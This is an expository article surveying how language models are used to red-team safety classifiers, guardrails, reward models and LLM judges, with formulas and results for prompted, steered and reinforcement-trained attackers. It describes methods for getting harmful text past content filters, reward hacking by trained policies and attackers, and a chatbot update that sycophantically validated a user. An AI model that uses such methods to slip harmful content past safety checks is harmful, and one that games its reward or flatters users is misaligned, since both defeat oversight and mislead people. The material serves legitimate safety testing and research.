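# Language models as automated red-teamers for classifiers and reward models

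## Learned evaluators and what it means to attack one

A learned evaluator is a model trained to judge text. Companies that run chatbots use several kinds. A classifier sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless, and one that screens another model's prompts or replies is called a guardrail. A reward model scores candidate replies during a chatbot's training. Each score is meant to predict how much people would prefer that reply, and training pushes the chatbot towards replies with high scores. An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) prompted to grade or compare answers.

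These models learned from examples, and no set of examples covers everything people can write, so each model gets some inputs wrong. Red teaming means looking for these failures before a hostile user finds them. In automated red teaming, a language model writes the inputs.

### Classifiers and thresholds

A text classifier gives a piece of text a score, usually the probability that the text is harmful or has some other property the classifier is meant to detect. Guardrails compute this score in different ways. Those in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) have a classification head, a small final layer that reduces the network's internal representation of the text to one number, followed by the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Other guardrails are language models that output words, and for these *OpenGuardrails* (2025) uses the probability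 that the output begins with "unsafe" rather than "safe".

The operator turns scores into verdicts by picking a threshold $\tau$ and blocking everything that scores $\tau$ or more. Harmful text that scores below the threshold is a false negative, and harmless text that scores at or above it is a false positive. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. In an example from *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a threshold of 0.03 blocks more prompts but risks more false positives, while 0.50 produces fewer false positives but may miss some harmful prompts.

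*Beyond Red-Teaming* gives two rules for choosing a classifier's threshold. One maximizes the sum of the share of harmful texts caught and the share of harmless texts passed. The other, more pessimistic rule sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so the classifier catches every harmful example in the collection. This guarantee doesn't extend to new texts, and an attacker's task is to write a harmful one that scores lower than all the known examples.

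In practice operators cannot lower the threshold very far. A guardrail that sees a million harmless prompts a day and wrongly flags 1% of them blocks 10,000 legitimate requests. Production guards therefore run at a small false-positive rate, according to *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), and some perform badly at that rate. The guard it tested that reasons before giving a verdict kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful items it catches) at a 1% false-positive rate. Nearly all its scores were at 0 or 1, which left no room to adjust the threshold. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better balanced of the 18 guardrail models that *TRACE* (2026) compared, still missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.11% of harmless ones. A count of successful attacks on a classifier therefore means little without the threshold, because an input that gets past at 0.50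 may well fail at 0.03.

### Reward models and preference pairs

A reward model takes in a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and puts out a single number $r(x,y)$, with no upper or lower limit. Nobody knows what the correct number for a limerick would be, so developers do not ask for one. They show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, then connects the choices to scores. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it sets the probability that people choose response $y_c$ over response $y_r$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs that people have judged:

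$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1, the predicted probability is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. With the right order and a gap of 3, the loss drops to about 0.05. Training therefore changes the model's weights most for pairs it ranks in the wrong order and very little for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

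The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1, so a reward model has no natural threshold, and a single score is neither right nor wrong on its own. The formula also constrains scores only for the kinds of responses that people compared. For a response unlike any of them, the score is an unconstrained extrapolation by the network.

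### What counts as a failure

A classifier fails when its verdict differs from the true label, which is the correct verdict under the standard it was built to apply. For example, a classifier fails if it passes as friendly a message that calls people snakes hiding in the grass, even though the message contains no offensive word. Attackers mostly look for false negatives, because those let harmful messages through, but blocking a harmless message is also a failure.

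For a reward model, a failure takes two responses. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, count an attack as successful if it produces responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt such that

$$R(x,y_1) > R(x,y_2) \quad \text{while} \quad R_{\text{gold}}(x,y_1) < R_{\text{gold}}(x,y_2)$$

Here $R$ is the reward model under attack and $R_{\text{gold}}$ is the gold reward, the score that the experimenters treat as correct. The condition holds when $R$ scores the worse response higher. Two responses of nearly equal quality can meet it by chance, so Bukharin and colleagues add a stricter test in their experiments with a simulated gold reward. The bad response must score above the average for ordinary responses under $R$ and more than 1.96 standard deviations below their average under $R_{\text{gold}}$. One failure they found is that a leading reward model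 gives high scores to responses that merely repeat the prompt.

Both definitions depend on a true label or a gold reward, which comes from outside the target and is much harder to obtain than the target's score.

### Why rare failures matter

An evaluator that was right 99.9% of the time would be good enough for most purposes if inputs arrived at random, but a filter faces people who choose their inputs. If one in a thousand rewordings of a forbidden request gets through, someone whose script tries 3,000 independent rewordings has about a 95% chance of at least one success, which may be all they need. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether anyone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and on how the developers test them.

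Selecting or training for high scores can exploit a reward model's errors even when nobody intends an attack. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. If one response in a thousand has a wildly inflated score, a sample of a thousand will often include such a response, and best-of-$n$ will select it. Reinforcement learning also favors these responses, because it changes the weights of the language model (the "policy") to make high-scoring responses more likely.

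Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what this does. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model play the part of the people. It labeled pairs of responses, the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then they optimized policies against the small models while checking the results with the large one. The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the score from the small model went on climbing. For best-of-$n$ sampling the gold score followed

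$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on things like the reward model's size. The formula peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance the policy is back to the quality it started with, and all the optimization has gone to waste.

A policy is reward hacking when it gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward model, without getting better at the intended task. Lambert separates this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. A reward-hacking policy earns more reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but the reward measures the wrong thing. His example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model validated a user who claimed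 to be a god and a prophet. Preference data that overweights supportiveness can reinforce such behavior.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They show that, over the full range of possible policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant or both put all policies in the same order. A reward model learned from a finite set of comparisons will not meet these conditions, so even a very good one can be hacked.

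More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. By that law, when the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, going from a thousand to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Their derivation assumes that whoever collects the comparisons picks the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. An attacker picks pairs that the reward model seems to rank wrongly, and experiments would have to measure how much more those pairs are worth.

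### The loop of attack and repair

Nearly all work on attacking evaluators fits a loop with five parts. An attacker writes an input. The target, the evaluator under attack, scores it. A labeler (a person, another model or a program) supplies the true label. If the label shows that the score was wrong, the input goes into a store of failures. Finally, the developers add the stored failures to the target's training data and retrain it, which is called adversarial training, and the next round begins against the new version.

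The early attackers in this loop were people. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but that a classifier marked as safe. Workers earned a point for each success and had two tries per point. Each round yielded 1,000 messages, and the researchers retrained the classifier on the messages from all rounds so far. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. After three rounds, the classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of how much it catches and how often its flags are right) of 67.6 on messages collected this way. A classifier trained on the same number of offensive messages, written without a classifier to fool, reached 41.8. Some of that gap must come from the retrained classifier having already seen this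 style of attack. Retraining also lowered F1 on the original test data, comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, from 83.3 to 78.0.

One advantage of using people, as Dinan and colleagues point out, is that they notice when a small change to a sentence changes its meaning, whereas a weak model may not. Each crowdworker therefore both wrote attacks and labeled them. If a language model writes the attacks instead, the labels have to come from somewhere else.

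The main reason to replace human attackers with a language model is cost. People are expensive, and they slow down as the target improves. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* that contractors attacking Redwood Research's injury classifier took longer to find each failure after it was retrained. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that relying on human writers limits both the number and the variety of failures found. They compared 2,598 human-written opening questions for a chatbot with half a million generated by their language model. Older automatic methods, which swapped characters or searched for odd strings, were also cheap, but their output was often arbitrary or unintelligible. A language model writes fluent text, and a one-sentence prompt can steer it towards a topic.

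### Judge and target

Perez and colleagues, however, attacked a chatbot and used a classifier as the judge, which is easy to confuse with attacking the classifier. Their attacker wrote half a million questions, the chatbot answered them, and the classifier decided whether each answer was offensive. The classifier marked 18,444 answers (3.7%) as offensive, so this count of the chatbot's failures depends on its accuracy.

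Perez and colleagues rewarded their attacker for a high harm score on the chatbot's answer. When the classifier itself is the target, the attacker instead needs a low harm score on a text that really is harmful. A person or another system has to confirm that the text is harmful, because the classifier's own score can't establish this.

Researchers who mean to attack a chatbot can also end up putting some of their effort into fooling the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined LLM judges in attacks on other models and found that they performed close to chance in adversarial settings. Human ratings of harmfulness stayed largely flat as the attacks were optimized further, which suggests that the optimization was partly fitting quirks of the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) deliberately attacks LLM judges and shows that long, optimized suffixes can substantially inflate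 the scores they give.

The idea of deliberately attacking a reward model predates all of these experiments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Amodei and five co-authors, observed that a system in training is in effect an adversary of its reward function, which is static and cannot respond. It proposed making the reward function an agent too, one that could look for scenarios that the system rates as high reward but a human labels as low. This agent would have to be more powerful than the system it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense" that the agenda left open. The agenda also suggested adversarial training for the learned parts of a reward function. Two years later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) named adversarial inputs as one possible source of reward hacking. It argued that better reward models would solve this problem in principle, but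 that whether they would in practice was arguably among the biggest open questions of the approach. The 2016 agenda did not implement its proposal, and Bukharin and colleagues note that doing so with human annotators, as it suggested, would be expensive and difficult.

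## Attackers that are prompted, shown examples or fine-tuned on past successes

Perez and colleagues tried four ways of making a language model write attacks. The three simplest are sampling from a prompt, adding earlier successes to the prompt as examples, and fine-tuning the model on those successes. The next section covers the fourth, reinforcement learning. The attacks targeted a chatbot running on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, rather than the classifier that judged its replies. The success rates are therefore shares of questions that drew an offensive reply.

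Other researchers have used similar methods against classifiers, where the attacker also has to keep its text harmful.

### Zero-shot, few-shot and supervised attackers

In zero-shot generation, the attacker (also Gopher) receives a one-line heading for a list of questions to ask someone, followed by the number 1, and writes the first item. Random sampling gives a different question on nearly every run. Perez and colleagues cut each output after its first question mark, discarded any output without one, and kept sampling until they had 500,000 different questions. The prompt contains no instruction to provoke, and many of the questions were small talk about work, school, family or hobbies, but 3.7% of the full set drew an offensive reply.

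Stochastic few-shot generation puts five of these questions into the prompt as items 1 to 5, and the model writes item 6. Every new question gets a fresh draw of five, which keeps the output varied. The chance of drawing question $i$ depends on $r_i$, the classifier's probability that the chatbot's reply to it was offensive:

$$P(i) \propto e^{r_i/T}$$

Perez and colleagues set the temperature $T$ to 0.1. A question scored 0.9 has weight $e^9$ and a question scored 0.1 has weight $e^1$, so the first is $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$ times as likely to be drawn. The factor needs to be that large because failures are rare in the pool. Suppose the 3.7% of questions that failed all scored 0.9 and the rest all scored 0.1. Failures would then make up about 99% of the draws at $T = 0.1$, but only about 8% at $T = 1$.

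The supervised method trains the attacker on 90% of the zero-shot questions that made the target model fail and keeps the rest for validation. This makes the attacker more likely to generate those questions and similar ones. Perez and colleagues went through the data only once, because more passes would have made the attacker more likely to repeat its training examples.

In *No Offense Taken*, Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) repeated the experiment with small public models, using a 770-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to attack the chatbot BlenderBot. They also added a variant that fine-tunes the attacker on questions that succeeded in the few-shot attack. The table gives the share of questions that drew an offensive reply and the Self-BLEU score, which measures how much the questions overlap in wording. A lower Self-BLEU score means more variety.

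| Attacker | Offensive replies, Perez and colleagues | Self-BLEU | Offensive replies, Srivastava and colleagues | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 1.67% | 37.0 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 14.7% | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuned on zero-shot successes | 8.7% | 49.8 | 3.71% | 45.0 |
| Fine-tuned on few-shot successes | – | – | 42.05% | 51.0 |

In both studies, few-shot prompting looks like the better choice. It at least doubled the success rate, reduced variety only slightly and needed no training. Fine-tuning on zero-shot successes reduced variety more, and its success rate was one percentage point higher than few-shot prompting's in the large model but much lower in the small one.

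Many of the successes behind the 42% in the last row are probably repeats of the same failure. The small model's few-shot questions repeatedly used one sexual word, and fine-tuning on them produced an attacker strongly biased towards sexually explicit questions.

Self-BLEU can miss it when an attacker narrows to one kind of attack. Perez and colleagues also ran the few-shot method with a 7-billion-parameter attacker and lowered $T$ from 1 to 0.001. The share of offensive replies rose from 5.4% to 13.4%, while Self-BLEU stayed at about 33. But the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8% to 36.1%. The attacker was increasingly provoking the chatbot with crude questions, but their wording varied enough to keep Self-BLEU steady. Crude questions are of little use against a harm classifier because it is likely to flag them.

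### Paraphrasing known failures

A language model can generate harmful text that a classifier misses by paraphrasing text it has already missed. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research used this method against a classifier meant to reject any story continuation in which somebody gets hurt. Contractors had written 1,492 training snippets that got past the classifier or an early retrained version of it. The researchers then gave GPT-3 a prompt with several examples of paraphrasing and an instruction to change names and details but keep the key events, especially any injury implied in the last sentence. They discarded the paraphrases that the classifier flagged and kept sampling until every snippet had 5 to 10 that passed.

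This produced 12,514 training snippets, about eight for each original. People then labeled them and found an injury in only 21%.

Part of the reason is that labelers had found an injury in only 46% of the originals. The filter probably accounts for much of the rest, because it keeps only paraphrases that pass the classifier. A paraphrase can pass because the classifier is wrong, or because GPT-3 dropped the injury and the classifier is right. The filter selects for both, and only a labeler can tell them apart.

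Even at 21%, the method yielded about 2,600 confirmed failures from fewer than 700 human ones. But they are all variations on something a contractor had already thought of. Training on paraphrases can help the classifier recognize a stabbing when the names and setting change, but paraphrasing will rarely produce a new kind of injury.

### Steering the text with the classifier's score

Redwood used the classifier only after GPT-3 had finished a paraphrase, whereas Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, used a classifier while GPT-3 was still writing. They wanted toxic statements about 13 minority groups that contained no slurs or swearwords, and harmless statements about the same groups, because toxicity classifiers often miss the former and flag the latter.

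They began with few-shot prompts. For each group, they collected 20 to 50 toxic examples and as many harmless ones. Each prompt listed five random examples, either all toxic or all harmless, and GPT-3 added another item to the list. Ordinary sampling from these prompts produced 260,012 statements. A second method, ALICE, produced 14,174 more.

ALICE changes how the model chooses its words. It uses beam search, which keeps several unfinished sentences at once (ten here), extends each by a token (a word or part of a word), and carries forward the ten best results. Normally "best" means most probable under the language model. ALICE adds the classifier's opinion to the score of each candidate token $w_{i+1}$:

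$$\lambda_L \log p_{\text{LM}}(w_{i+1} \mid w_{0:i}) + \lambda_C \log p_{\text{CLF}}(w_{0:i+1})$$

The first term is the language model's probability for the token, given the text so far. In the second term, $p_{\text{CLF}}$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong class for the text including the new token. Hartvigsen and colleagues used toxic prompts and the probability of "benign" to look for false negatives, and harmless prompts and the probability of "toxic" to look for false positives.

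Both terms had a weight of 0.5, which ranks candidates by the product of the two probabilities. Suppose that after a toxic prompt, one token has a probability of 0.20, and the classifier would give the resulting text a 0.10 probability of being benign. Another token has a probability of 0.05, and the classifier would give its text a 0.60 probability of being benign. The products are 0.02 and 0.03, so the less likely token ranks higher.

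The score has the same weakness as Redwood's filter. A sentence that starts toxic and ends harmlessly raises $p_{\text{CLF}}$ just as well as a toxic sentence that the classifier misclassifies. To check for this, Hartvigsen and colleagues generated one statement with ALICE and one without it from each of 125 prompts, then compared human annotators' labels with those of HateBERT, the classifier ALICE was steering against. HateBERT was wrong on 33 of the ALICE statements (26.4%) and 21 of the ordinary ones (16.8%). But when the prompt was toxic, the annotators judged only 40.3% of the ALICE statements toxic, against 67.7% of the ordinary ones, which means that much of the steering had just made the text less toxic.

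ALICE did better in a larger check of 8,960 statements. HateBERT missed 58.97% of the ALICE statements that annotators judged toxic, compared with 26.88% of the toxic statements from ordinary sampling. The cleaning-up effect also disappeared, as 66.86% of the ALICE statements from toxic prompts were toxic, compared with 57.91% for ordinary sampling. The larger sample did not pair statements by prompt, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two checks. If the larger check's figures are right, roughly 39% of ALICE's attempts from toxic prompts produced toxic statements that HateBERT missed, compared with 16% without steering.

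For harmless statements the gain was small. HateBERT wrongly flagged 15.51% of those from ALICE and 11.35% of the others.

These failures are partly specific to HateBERT. On the human-checked test set, Hartvigsen and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic statement above a random harmless one, which does not depend on a threshold. HateBERT scored 0.72 on ordinary statements but 0.44 on those steered by ALICE, below the 0.5 expected by chance. A different classifier, ToxDectRoBERTa, fell only from 0.65 to 0.59.

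ALICE also needs a numerical score from the classifier for unfinished sentences at every step. The classifier's owner can get these scores easily, but they are hard to get for an outsider who sees only whether a post went through.

Classifiers can make mistakes on machine-written text even when the model wasn't steered to fool them. *HateBench* (2025) tested eight hate-speech detectors on 7,838 samples written by six language models and labeled by three people. The detectors generally worked, but they did worse on text from newer versions of the models. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) points out that most toxicity classifiers were trained on text written by people, often from a single source such as Twitter, which is one likely reason for the drop.

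### Asking a model to fool a classifier

A capable model can also take the attack as an explicit task. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM can Fool Itself*, used the same model as attacker and target. The target was a general language model that classifies text according to a prompt, much as an LLM judge does. Their method, PromptAttack, builds a request from three parts:

- the original text and its correct label
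- the objective, which is a new version with the same meaning that the model would classify differently
- one of nine instructions for how to change the text, such as introducing typos, swapping in synonyms or paraphrasing the sentence

An automatic filter then checks that the new version is close enough to the original. For edits to letters and words, it allows changes to at most 15% of the words, and it also requires a minimum BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. If a version fails the filter, the original text replaces it and the attack normally fails.

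The tasks came from GLUE, a set of standard language tests, and none involved a safety filter. In one task, the model judges whether a line from a film review is positive or negative. Adding the word "simply" to a negative line made GPT-3.5 call it positive.

Single instructions had low average success rates against GPT-3.5, from 3.2% for using synonyms to 14.6% for changing up to two letters. These rates are shares of the examples the model had classified correctly. Trying all nine instructions and keeping any version that worked raised the average to 42.5%. If the instructions had succeeded independently of one another, they would together have fooled the model on about 60% of the examples, so they must often have succeeded on the same ones.

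Adding five sample edits to each instruction raised the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 to 48.3%, but lowered it from 50.8% to 40.1% for the smaller Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 copied the arrow between "before" and "after" in the samples, so it produced text that the filter rejected. Few-shot prompting helps only if the attacker can separate an example's content from its formatting.

PromptAttack did much worse in later tests. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) ran its strongest version on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B with the filters switched off, and it succeeded on at most 1.15% of inputs in any test. The tasks had also changed, to detecting spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news, so better models may not explain the whole drop. Still, typos and stray words seem to have stopped working.

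Attacks worked much better when the attacker received feedback. In Sultana and colleagues' Dynamic Deceptor, one model explains why the target gave its verdict, another turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. A fourth checks that the rewrite still resembles the original. If the target classifies the rewrite correctly, or the checker rejects it, the process starts again from the explanation, for up to eight rounds in total. Static Deceptor omits the first two models and only tells the attacker whether its last attempt fooled the target and passed the check. Against GPT-4o, the dynamic version succeeded on 47% to 97% of inputs, depending on the task, and the static version on 25% to 92%. The dynamic version cost about 7 cents per input and the static version 1.5 cents.

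Those rates are reliable only if the checker judges similarity well. With Llama-3-70B in every role, the static version beat the dynamic one on both spam datasets, by 74% to 64% on one of them. Sultana and colleagues read the rewrites and found that many of the static ones were short fragments of the original message, which the Llama checker had still rated as very similar. A spam message without its sales pitch may no longer be spam. The highest rates, on hateful or offensive posts, are also somewhat suspect because a rewrite can keep the gist of a post but lose whatever made it offensive.

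*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker against fact-checking systems that look up evidence for a claim and then label it true or false. The attacker received only that label and had ten tries per claim. One agent rewrote the claim, and another revised the first agent's instructions after each failure. Automatic checks tested whether the rewrite was coherent and still made the same assertion.

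The attack flipped 20% to 40% of verdicts on systems built around modern language models, and 97% on an older system that finds evidence by matching words. Without the second agent, the rates on the modern systems were 15% to 36%. Revising the instructions helped most against the targets that were hardest to fool, raising the rate by up to 10 percentage points. Older attacks that swap individual words or characters flipped at most 3.9%. Those attacks need the target's probabilities, so Bethany and colleagues had to develop them on stand-in models, which makes the comparison uneven.

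### What sampling leaves out

All these attackers draw on text that a language model is already likely to write. A zero-shot attacker finds a failure in proportion to how often it writes the text that triggers it. If a type of question comes up once in ten million samples, a run of 500,000 has about a 5% chance of including one, while a person who thinks of the question can type it on the first try.

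Perez and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. An attacker with biases from its training data will write more about some groups and topics than others, and a failure that is rare in the test may be common in real use. They suggest generating a very large number of test cases, examining small clusters of failures as well as large ones, and writing separate prompts for particular topics. Writing separate prompts works well, but somebody has to think of the topics.

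Examples and fine-tuning do not remove the limit, because both start from failures that sampling or people have already found. If the pool contains no failures of some type, few-shot prompting cannot include one as an example and supervised fine-tuning cannot train on one. Steering is more flexible because it can favor tokens that the model would seldom choose. But ALICE could choose only among the 100 most likely tokens at each step, because OpenAI's GPT-3 API did not return probabilities for the others.

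The feedback methods of 2025 and 2026 adapt to the target, but only within the prompt for the current text. The attacker's weights don't change, so what worked on one text doesn't carry over to the next. Reinforcement learning does change the weights. It raised the success rate of Perez and colleagues' attacker above 40%, but made the attacks far less varied.

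## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning against classifiers

In reinforcement learning, the attacker learns from its own attempts. It writes a text, a classifier scores it, a formula converts the score into a reward, and training makes texts that earn high rewards more likely. After thousands of repetitions, the attacker may regularly write texts that the original language model would almost never have produced.

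### The objective

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, describe the standard objective, which is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the attacker, $R(x)$ is the reward for text $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of a language model, usually the one training started from. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the attacker's word choices move away from those of the frozen copy, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the attacker can drift into gibberish that scores well.

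Perez and colleagues wanted offensive replies from a chatbot, so their reward rises with $r$, the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive:

$$R = -\log(1 - r)$$

The reward for a question is about 0.11 if the reply has $r = 0.1$ and about 2.30 if it has $r = 0.9$. The reward has no upper limit. Raising $r$ from 0.9 to 0.99 adds another 2.30, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.9, so the attacker keeps gaining as it pushes $r$ closer to 1. An output without a question mark receives a reward of −3.

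Perez and colleagues started training from the attacker they had already fine-tuned on zero-shot successes. They gave the KL penalty a weight of 0.40, 0.35 or 0.30 and gave the reward the remaining weight. The table's last column shows the share of three-word sequences that were unique, another measure of variety.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
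|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned attacker, before reinforcement learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| KL weight 0.40 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| KL weight 0.30 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| People | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

With the strongest penalty, the attacker succeeded about as often as the human writers, and its questions were slightly less varied. With the weakest penalty, it succeeded more than three times as often as the human writers, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had learned to ask what someone would do if they were invisible, which tends to draw an offensive reply.

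### Why attackers collapse

This is mode collapse, and part of the cause is the objective itself. In theory, the attacker that maximizes it writes each text with probability

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

which resembles the formula for drawing few-shot examples, with $\beta$ in place of the temperature. Under Perez and colleagues' reward and $\beta = 0.5$, a question that scores 0.9 becomes 81 times more likely relative to one that scores 0.1. A question that scores 0.99 gains a further factor of 100 over the one at 0.9, although a developer would count both as failures.

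But the formula also leaves the relative probabilities of two equally scored questions unchanged. An ideally trained attacker would therefore keep asking all the questions that work equally well. Real training falls short of this because the attacker learns only from texts it writes. Once one pattern starts to succeed, it fills more of the samples and earns more of the reward, and the alternatives soon appear too rarely to be reinforced. Hong and colleagues give largely the same explanation and add that neither the reward nor the KL penalty favors novelty.

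They also tried increasing $\beta$, which made the attacks more varied but less successful, and no value they tried made them both varied and successful. Sampling at a higher temperature during training increased variety somewhat, but much less than rewarding novelty directly.

### Rewarding a classifier's mistakes

When the classifier is the target, the reward has to go up when its verdict is wrong. Apple researchers used a simple version of this to train an attacker against a guardrail. The reward in Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*, is

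$$r = \mathbb{1}[\hat{y} \neq y^*]\,(1 - s_{y^*})$$

where $y^*$ is the true label, $\hat{y}$ is the guardrail's verdict and $s_{y^*}$ is the probability it gives to the true label. The first factor is 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 otherwise. With two possible labels, an attack that leaves the true label at 0.51 earns nothing, and one that gets it down to 0.49 earns 0.51. Training raised the attack success rate by only about 6% over prompting the same kind of model. One possible reason is that near misses earn nothing, so an attack that lowers the guardrail's confidence from 0.99 to 0.55 teaches the attacker no more than one that changes nothing.

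*CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), which attacks misinformation detectors, rejects reinforcement learning for a similar reason. Successes are rare at the start, so the attacker must find them by chance, and every attempt uses a query that the target system may charge for. By contrast, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Know Thine Enemy*, report better attacks with fewer queries from an attacker that learns from its past successes and failures against credibility classifiers. The objection in *CAMOUFLAGE* is strongest for outsiders, because a developer testing its own classifier can see the exact scores and run it as often as it likes.

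Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, used those scores to reward partial progress. They started from a model trained to paraphrase sentences and fine-tuned it to write paraphrases that a classifier gets wrong. For an original $x$ with label $y$ and a paraphrase $x'$, the reward is

$$r(x,x') = \max\big(0,\ \min(\alpha,\ \eta\,\delta(x,x')\,V(x,x'))\big)$$

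The core of the formula is $V = f(x)_y - f(x')_y$, the drop in the classifier's probability for the correct label. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.70, $V$ is 0.25, and the paraphrase earns something even though the verdict hasn't changed. The constant $\eta$ scales the reward, $\alpha$ caps it, and the outer maximum stops it from going below zero. The factor $\delta$ is 1 if the paraphrase meets all the constraints and 0 if it breaks any of them, so an invalid paraphrase earns nothing however badly it fools the classifier. There were five constraints:

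- A model trained to spot contradictions gives less than a 0.2 probability that the paraphrase contradicts the original.
- The two sentences have a similarity in meaning of at least 0.8, as measured by a sentence-embedding model.
- Another model gives at least a 0.5 probability that the paraphrase is acceptable English.
- The lengths differ by no more than 30 characters.
- The paraphrase does not add a word like "however" or "nonetheless" at the start or end.

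Before updating the weights, Roth and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty and a baseline from the reward. The baseline was the average reward of recent paraphrases of the same original sentence, so that easy sentences didn't count for more than hard ones.

The main targets were classifiers that judge the sentiment of film reviews and financial news. The attacker wrote 48 paraphrases of each sentence and succeeded if at least one met the constraints and changed the classifier's label. With beam search, training raised the success rate from 14.5% to 85.5% on film reviews and from 11.3% to 88.1% on financial news. These figures come from the best of several runs, which varied widely. TextFooler, an attack that swaps individual words, reached 67.7% and 50.9% under the same constraints with slightly more queries. The strongest word-swapping attack succeeded slightly more often than the trained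 attacker, at 93.9% and 91.2%, but needed about 1,000 queries per sentence or more. The trained attacker's 48 queries exclude those made during training, which are worthwhile only if there are many sentences to attack.

The last two constraints in the list exist because the attacker had found ways around the others, by writing very short sentences and by softening reviews with a stray "nonetheless". During training it also padded sentences with "and and and", inserted phone numbers, switched a few words into French and sometimes reversed the meaning. Roth and colleagues call some of this reward hacking. The constraints did not catch all of it, and in a small human check only 59% of the trained attacker's successes kept their original label.

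### A small attacker and a stand-in target

In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a much more limited attacker. It uses BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, to suggest replacements for individual tokens. Training changes only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million weights. The reward is again the drop in the target's confidence in the true label.

During training, the attacker replaces tokens at random positions. In an actual attack, it first removes each token in turn to find which ones most affect the target's output. It then tries up to 40 replacements at each of the most influential positions, keeping those that most reduce the target's confidence, until the classification changes or it runs out of queries.

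Chen and colleagues also built a reward for similarity in meaning, but no weighting of it did consistently better than the others, and they set its weight to zero in their final attacker. They didn't use a KL penalty either. The altered text stays close to the original mainly because the attacker can replace at most three tokens per text.

They first tested it on natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, replacing a final period with the letter "g" changed the classifier's output from "follows" to "neither". The attack reduced accuracy to 2.03%, 0.90% and 0.80% on three test sets, using 13 to 16 queries on average. Without reinforcement learning, the same attacker reduced accuracy to 5.73%, 3.00% and 2.10%. Most of the drop therefore came from trying plausible words in the right places,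 and training removed around two thirds of the remaining correct answers. The reward does not include a check of the true label, so some of the counted errors may be correct classifications of sentences whose meaning had changed.

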